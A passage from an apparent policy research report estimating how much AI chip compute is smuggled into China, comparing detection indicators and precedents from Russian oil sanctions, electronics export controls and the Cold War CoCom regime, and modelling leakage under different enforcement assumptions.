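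In September 2026, C4ADS (2026) combined these records with South-East Asian trade data and company registers. It searched procurement contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026 for restricted models by name, and checked who sold them and what ties the buyers had. It found 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, at universities and research institutes. The orders were often part of multimillion-dollar contracts for many products, and the sellers tended to be regional companies with no established authorisation to sell Nvidia's products. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry.

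The 50 shipments that C4ADS traced to Hong Kong and China in the trade data were worth $268,000 on average, less than the price of one new server, so the method found small traders rather than large networks. Searching by model name also misses anyone who disguises what they ship.

Procurement records need careful reading, as the examples in C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) show. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, awarded a contract for four A100s. Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s and ten gaming cards but had not yet awarded the contract. Peking University's order was for restricted networking equipment, not AI chips.

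An awarded contract for Nvidia chips does not prove recent smuggling, because the dealer may have had old stock. Nvidia could legally sell the A100 to China until October 2022 and the A800 until October 2023. A contract for B300s would be much better evidence, because Nvidia has never been allowed to sell that model there.

Larger collections have the same limits. Costello (2026), of the data company WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traced 374 companies involved in the trade. About 500 of the records show military units seeking Nvidia hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*. Costello told reporters that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. But The New York Times' *Chinese Military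 Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* notes that the records document suppliers' agreements to deliver, not the deliveries themselves. The records are therefore convincing evidence of who wants the chips, but weaker evidence that those buyers received them.

Procurement records don't show how many chips are smuggled in total. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 5,000 times the number of chips C4ADS found in six and a half months. Private companies, which probably buy most smuggled chips, do not have to publish their orders. The records also mostly list older models. WireScreen found that Tsinghua University was still awarding contracts for A100s and H100s between November 2025 and May 2026, when about half of newly smuggled chips were probably B200s or B300s. If publicity becomes embarrassing, institutions can describe chips by their specifications rather than by name, or stop publishing.

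Chips can also be detected once they are in use. Liu reports in *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* that the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 B300s through monitoring systems linked to China Telecom's network. This is direct evidence that the chips arrived, but dealers were already quoting prices for B300 servers about ten months earlier, and an owner can avoid detection by securing the monitoring system.

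### The indicators compared

Nobody has a complete list of ships that violated sanctions or chips that were smuggled to test these indicators against, so the last column is a judgement rather than a measured error rate. The delays are approximate.

| Indicator | What it measures | Delay | How evaders adapt | How often it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Oil** | | | | |
| Gaps in AIS signals | Possible hidden port calls | Days | Broadcast false positions | Often, especially near wars |
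| False AIS positions | Attempts to hide a ship's location | Days, if images are available | Make the false track more realistic | Seldom, if an image contradicts the signal |
| Satellite radar and photographs | Ships present at a given place | Hours to days | Move to waters with less coverage | Seldom about location; no evidence of price |
| Ship-to-ship transfers | Possible changes of cargo | Days to weeks | Use new places or several transfers | Often, unless the oil's origin is known |
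| Customs comparisons | Oil with a false origin | A few months | Name another country of origin | Sometimes, because of genuine re-exports |
| Discount | Price that sanctioned sellers give up | Days to weeks | Hide income in freight charges | Often, unless analysts separate out freight |
| **Chips** | | | | |
| Resale markup | Scarcity compared with demand | Weeks | Quote prices privately | Often, without data on quantities |
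| Mismatched trade totals | Servers with inconsistent destinations | A few months | Change routes or product codes | Often for two countries; less often with prices per server |
| Individual shipment records | Named sellers, buyers and goods | Seven months to over two years | Use shell companies and false descriptions | Seldom when they name the model, but they miss most of the trade |
| Procurement records | Orders by public institutions | Six months or more | Bundle orders or omit model names | Seldom about demand; often about delivery and timing |
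| Chips visible on networks | Chips in use in China | About ten months in the one known case | Secure the monitoring systems | Probably seldom, but they reveal very few chips |

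## How far oil can inform an estimate for compute

Signs of evasion appear within days in the oil trade but often take months in the chip trade. Lessons from oil could help fill the gaps in the chip record, but they may not all apply, because the two goods are very different. Some of the differences make chips easier to smuggle than oil, and others make them harder.

### How the goods differ

Russia pumps its own oil, so Western governments can only restrict the ships, insurance and customers it needs to sell that oil. Many refineries can process it, and Russia needs only some of them to buy it. Advanced AI chips, by contrast, come from a handful of companies, with Nvidia far ahead of the rest. Large-scale diversion would be much harder if Nvidia and the server makers refused a customer's new orders until it had switched on everything it had already bought. This concentration reduces leakage,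 but mainly at the first sale. In *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*, a study of Western electronics in Russia, Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues (2024) argue that control has to begin when a manufacturer sells to a distributor, because the goods become harder to trace after that.

Servers also have serial numbers, whereas traders can relabel Iranian crude as Malaysian. A serial number can help investigators trace a server found in China back to its first buyer, which raises the detection rate. It raises the interception rate less, because customs officers can't read it without opening the crate. Tankers also have permanent identification numbers, so the advantage over oil is smaller than it seems.

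AI servers are much smaller than oil cargoes of the same value, which makes them easier to smuggle and pushes leakage up. At $60 a barrel, an Aframax tanker's cargo of 700,000 barrels is worth $42 million. The same sum buys 105 AI servers at $400,000 each, which fit into a few lorries. In the model by Cardoso and colleagues, the shadow fleet grows gradually because ships are expensive, but chip smugglers can use ordinary air freight. They need plausible buyers instead, which cost much less than ships. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a comparison of Cold War export controls with today's, cites American officials who say that Chinese and Russian buyers can set up a shell company within days, while exposing one can take years.

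Chips can also be used for years, whereas oil is used up when it burns. If governments start enforcing an oil sanction two years late, they can still reduce all later revenue, but enforcing chip restrictions two years late doesn't remove the chips already smuggled in. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. If smuggling had stopped completely then and China's other compute had doubled from 1.2 to 2.4 million H100-equivalents, smuggled chips would still supply 22% of the total, down from 35%.

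By contrast, the need for installation and support should make compute restrictions more effective, but probably not by much. A large cluster needs power, cooling, fast networking and people who can repair it, and Nvidia would not service a smuggled one. Soviet factories struggled with similar problems. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, managers of one Soviet plant made British exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands and the number of turns. Chinese companies already run large data centres and need much less help than those factories did.

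Renting compute has no equivalent in the oil trade. It increased leakage for years, but operators can cut off a customer, so the November 2026 rule could reverse some of this leakage.

Overall, these differences make chip controls easier to evade than oil sanctions unless governments use their power over the first sale. In the Super Micro case, that power did little to prevent smuggling because people at the seller allegedly helped the smugglers.

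### The politics of shortage

In March 2026 the US Treasury issued its first oil waiver three days after the price jumped. A shortage can also prevent new sanctions. KSE Institute's *Sanctions and the Russian Economy* (2026) concludes that the disruption from the Iran war stopped governments from taking more far-reaching measures against Russian energy exports. They kept adding ships to their sanctions lists but did not change the sanctions' basic design.

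A chip shortage, by contrast, gives American AI companies a reason to support the controls. But they would gain little directly. Smuggled chips make up only about 3% of the world's AI compute, so even ending smuggling entirely would hardly ease a worldwide shortage. Their stronger motive is probably to hold back their Chinese rivals, and they have that motive even when chips are plentiful.

Nvidia's lost revenue creates pressure to loosen the controls, but less so during a shortage, when the controls cost Nvidia little because it can sell every chip elsewhere. The lost sales would matter more if demand outside China fell. We might therefore expect oil sanctions to weaken when oil is scarce, but chip controls to weaken when chips are plentiful. The record only partly supports this, since Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, lobbied for sales to China even while the company was selling huge numbers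 of chips elsewhere.

The closest equivalent to an oil shortage is a shortage of something China controls, such as minerals. A lack of minerals hurts American manufacturers much as a lack of oil hurts drivers. China's control of minerals helped it win looser rules on chip-design software in 2025, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* counts the return of H20 sales as part of the same exchange.

The scandal around Huang may have affected the timing of the November rule more than its content. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal, but a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) calls it "long-awaited".

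Oil sanctions therefore don't provide a useful estimate of how much demand loosens chip rules. Anyone estimating leakage has to either assume the rules stay fixed or guess how negotiations with Beijing will go.

### Western electronics in Russia

Russia's imports of Western electronics resemble the AI chip trade more closely than the oil trade does. The restricted country is the buyer, the goods are small and valuable, and many manufacturers are in countries that apply the controls. In 2022 the United States, the EU, Japan and their partners restricted goods that Russia needs for weapons, from processors to machine tools. Bilousova and colleagues used Russian customs records to track 45 categories that governments considered most important.

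| Period | Average monthly imports | Change from before the controls |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 to February 2022 | $1.04 billion | – |
| March to July 2022 | $0.57 billion | −46% |
| August to December 2022 | $1.04 billion | None |
| January to October 2023 | $0.93 billion | −10% |

Imports recovered after about six months, whereas it was ten months before shadow tankers carried most of Russia's crude. Even the 10% fall in imports in 2023 may be overstated, because Russia stocked up before the invasion, importing $1.59 billion a month in the last quarter of 2021. Without that quarter, the average before the controls was about $0.89 billion a month, slightly less than in 2023.

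Later figures from the same institute look very different. In *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) find that imports fell by more than half for an extended period. They rely on what other countries report sending to Russia, because complete Russian records are no longer available. They warn that this undercounts the trade, partly because the United Arab Emirates publishes no detailed figures and China and Hong Kong seem to report too little. For 2022 and 2023, the Russian records are the better guide.

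Imports measured in dollars can also hide a fall in quantity. A Bank of Finland study reported by Fortune (2025) found that the median price Russia paid for sanctioned products from China rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024. Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* reports that Russia's imports of Chinese ball bearings rose by 76% in value while their volume fell by 13%, so the price roughly doubled.

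*Trade sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of goods and compares sanctioned products with others. It finds that total imports of the sanctioned products were down by 27% through 2023, even counting goods that arrived through third countries. Russian companies that had depended on these imports lost 14% of their output. Russia's oil exports did not fall in volume, which suggests that new buyers for oil are easier to find than new suppliers of technology.

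The markups are harder to compare. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) estimate in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* that in 2025 Russia paid China about 300% more for priority goods than China's other customers did. Yet Russia's markup over world prices, averaged across all its suppliers, was below 50% for most of the war. They warn that such results depend heavily on the method. Smuggled AI chips had markups of about 30% to 110% in 2024 and 2025, well within the range of these estimates.

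Russia also had a large industrial country willing to supply it with substitutes, which China lacks. Ribakova (2025), in *Export Controls and Technology Transfer*, told a US congressional commission that China and Hong Kong were involved in 90% of Russia's priority imports in 2023, by value. Just under half of all the priority imports were made in China by Chinese companies, where Western controls could hardly reach them. About 42% of the priority imports circumvented or violated the controls. China has no comparable foreign supplier of AI chips, so it has to smuggle them, rent them or make its own.

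The most advanced goods were the hardest for Russia to replace. The Netherlands had been its main source of the highest-priority integrated circuits, sending about $20 million worth a month in 2021. Hong Kong then became the largest supplier, but Risinger and colleagues find that its shipments hardly made up for the loss of the Dutch supply alone. This is some reason to expect less leakage for AI chips than for electronics in general.

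Trade in electronics differed most clearly from trade in oil in its response to the American threat against foreign banks in December 2023. The discount on Russian oil rose by only $4. India's monthly exports of one group of electronics to Russia, however, grew from an average of at most $10 million in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024. An American official had reportedly warned Indian banks in July, and by September these exports had fallen to $7 million. China's total exports to Russia had already dropped by 16% in March, which Ribakova links to the December threat.

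The contrast arises partly because the threat targeted military goods rather than oil. Russian buyers also found ways around it, including small specialist banks, payments through Central Asia and barter. Still, *The Limited Effectiveness of Sanctions on Russia* (2025) also uses a model to show that targeted secondary sanctions can impede imports of critical technology. Anyone who buys billions of dollars' worth of servers needs a bank too, so a similar threat might work against chip smugglers, though the court cases don't test this.

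### The Cold War precedent

From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when it covered a narrow list of goods. Relations with Moscow improved in the 1970s, and members' exceptions to the rules grew to thousands a year, with allies requesting more as Washington did. The United States let an American company sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped them improve their missiles.

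The Soviet Union also ran a large smuggling and spying operation. The US Defense Department calculated that this reduced the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. If so, the Soviets were catching up by about 0.6 years a year. But the department wanted strict controls, so it had a reason to emphasise the losses. Maurice Mountain, who had run the department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that the controls had contributed to a lead of only two to five years.

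The best-known violation shows how evasion can spread among legitimate companies. Toshiba, the Japanese manufacturer, refused to sell the Soviets advanced milling machines until it learned that French companies were selling them similar equipment. Toshiba's machines helped make Soviet submarines quieter.

Unlike the oil sanctions, CoCom's export controls weakened over decades rather than months, and much of the leakage came from exceptions that governments approved themselves. Improved relations with Moscow explain the timing better than a rise in Soviet demand does. In these respects, CoCom resembles the decisions on the H20 and H200 more than the oil waivers of 2026. Its history also suggests that an estimate based only on smuggling will miss much of the leakage over a longer period.

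CoCom can't provide a leakage share, because its effects were measured in years of delay rather than quantities of goods. China is also a harder target than the Soviet bloc, which accounted for at most a tenth of CoCom members' trade. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and its companies make much better use of the technology they obtain than the Soviet economy did. *Hard Then, Harder Now* also suggests that the controls may be speeding up Chinese innovation. Its examples, such as Huawei's phones and DeepSeek's AI models, show that China progressed under the controls, but not that it would have progressed more slowly without them.

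### A simple estimate of erosion

The following estimate of the leakage share is this report's own calculation from four inputs. It covers only smuggled chips, assumes the rules stay the same, and ignores chips China already had when the rule began.

Demand for smuggled chips, W, is the number of H100-equivalents that Chinese buyers would take from smugglers if officers never stopped a shipment, for each one that China obtains from legal imports and its own factories. Rentals give a rough idea of W. ChinaTalk estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies were renting almost 1 million H100-equivalents abroad and China had almost 1.4 million from legal imports and domestic production, which suggests a W of about 0.7. W could be as low as 0.35 if renting satisfied some of the demand for smuggled chips, or as high as 1.4 if buyers wanted far more than they could rent.

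**Markup.** Markups of 25%, 50% and 100% give break-even interception rates of 12%, 27% and 45%, with handling costs of 10% and no fine.

Nobody knows what share of shipments officers intercept, so the assumed rates are 5% when enforcement is weak and 20% when it is strong.

**Build-up time.** Smuggling grows steadily from zero to its full level over 10 to 18 months. Shadow tankers' share of Russia's crude took ten months to rise above half and stay there, and was 85% about 18 months after the price cap began. The alleged Super Micro scheme also took roughly 18 months to reach its peak.

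Smugglers differ in skill, so the trade should shrink gradually as the interception rate q approaches the break-even rate q\*. The simplest assumption is a straight line, which gives

smuggled compute ÷ other compute = W × (1 − q/q\*) × R.

Here R is the average level of smuggling over a period t, as a fraction of its full level. If smuggling takes a time T to reach its full level, R is t/(2T) when t is no longer than T, and 1 − T/(2t) when t is longer.

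For example, if W is 0.7, the markup is 50%, enforcement is weak and the build-up time is 14 months, the term for enforcement is 1 − 5/26.7 = 0.81. After three years, R is 1 − 14/72, which is also 0.81. Smuggled compute is then 0.7 × 0.81 × 0.81 = 0.46 times other compute, and the leakage share is 0.46 ÷ 1.46, or 31%.

The ranges in the table combine low demand with a slow build-up and high demand with a fast one.

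| Markup | Weak enforcement, 1 year | Weak enforcement, 3 years | Strong enforcement, 1 year | Strong enforcement, 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6–32% | 13–41% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 9–40% | 18–49% | 3–17% | 6–23% |
| 100% | 9–42% | 19–52% | 6–31% | 13–40% |

Smuggling would not fall to exactly zero, because some smugglers would misjudge the risk and a military laboratory might pay any price. But it is plausible that the same enforcement that nearly stops smuggling at a low markup would leave much of it in place at a high one.

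### Which input matters most

We can compare the inputs by changing them one at a time in the example above. Without any changes, the example gives a leakage share of 20% after one year and 31% after three.

| Input changed | Leakage share after 1 year | Leakage share after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Demand, W from 0.35 to 1.4 | 11–33% | 19–48% |
| Interception rate, from 20% down to 5% | 7–20% | 12–31% |
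| Markup, from 25% to 100% | 15–21% | 25–33% |
| Build-up time, from 18 months down to 10 | 16–25% | 30–33% |

Demand affects the estimate most, and oil provides no evidence of how many chips Chinese companies want. Oil is most informative about the build-up time, which hardly affects the estimate after three years but matters more in the first year. If chip networks recovered as fast as Russia's electronics imports, in about six months, the first-year share would be 30%.

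The interception rate matters almost as much as demand, and its effect depends on the markup. With strong enforcement, increasing the markup from 25% to 100% raises the three-year share from zero to 24%, while the same increase adds only eight percentage points with weak enforcement.

The calculation would be misleading for the markups of 350% or more that dealers quoted in late 2026. If those prices rose because dealers had run out of servers, smugglers were delivering less, but the calculation predicts that they would deliver more. It works only when strong demand causes the markup.

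### Checking against 2024 and 2025

Counted from October 2023, when BIS closed the main gap in its first chip rule, the rule was about two years old at the end of 2025. With a 50% markup and weak enforcement, the calculation gives a two-year leakage share of 29% (range 15% to 47%). Epoch AI's figures imply 35% (range 19% to 57%), and ChinaTalk's imply 25%.

The calculation fits 2024 less well. It gives 20% for the first year, although its range starts at 9%. CNAS estimated that smuggled chips supplied 10% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, and Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggling would raise this to roughly 15%. One likely reason for the gap is that Nvidia was legally selling large numbers of H20s to China that year, which made the smuggled share smaller.

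This agreement is only weak support. W comes from ChinaTalk's figures, which are also the source of one of the estimates used for the check. The interception rate is an assumption, and the ranges are so wide that some agreement was likely anyway.

The growth in smuggling is a somewhat better test because it doesn't depend on W or the interception rate. The calculation predicts that smugglers deliver 1.7 times as much in the second year as in the first if the build-up takes 10 months, and 2.75 times as much if it takes 18. In Epoch AI's median estimates, the number of smuggled chips grew 1.7-fold from 2024 to 2025, which fits the faster build-up. Their total computing power tripled, which is more than even the slower build-up predicts, but part of that growth came from newer chip models. Both years' totals are also uncertain enough that the growth could fit either build-up time.

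### What two years of data cannot identify

Two annual totals can't separate strong demand from weak enforcement. The calculation gives the same leakage share in every year for a W of 0.7, a 50% markup and weak enforcement as for a W of 1.02, a 100% markup and strong enforcement. Prices don't rule out either case, because both markups are within the range that smugglers charged in 2024 and 2025. Even ten years of leakage shares would not distinguish the two cases without separate evidence on demand or interception.

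They also cannot show that smuggling grew. If investigators detected 15% of smuggled chips in the first year and 25% in the second, an analyst who assumed the same detection rate for both years would calculate 1.7-fold growth even if the trade had stayed the same size. More reporting and more prosecutions could raise the detection rate by that much.

Annual figures also can't separate the effect of the spring 2025 H20 restriction from the effects of the B200's arrival or the rush to beat the May deadline.

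The most important unknown for a forecast is whether smuggling has levelled off. If the networks had reached their full size by 2025, they would deliver about 280,000 chips in 2026, the same as Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025. If the trade kept growing at the same rate, they would deliver about 460,000. The two available data points fit both paths equally well. Data for 2026 will also be hard to interpret, because licensed H200s began to arrive during the year and the new rule on remote access gave Chinese companies another reason to turn to smugglers.
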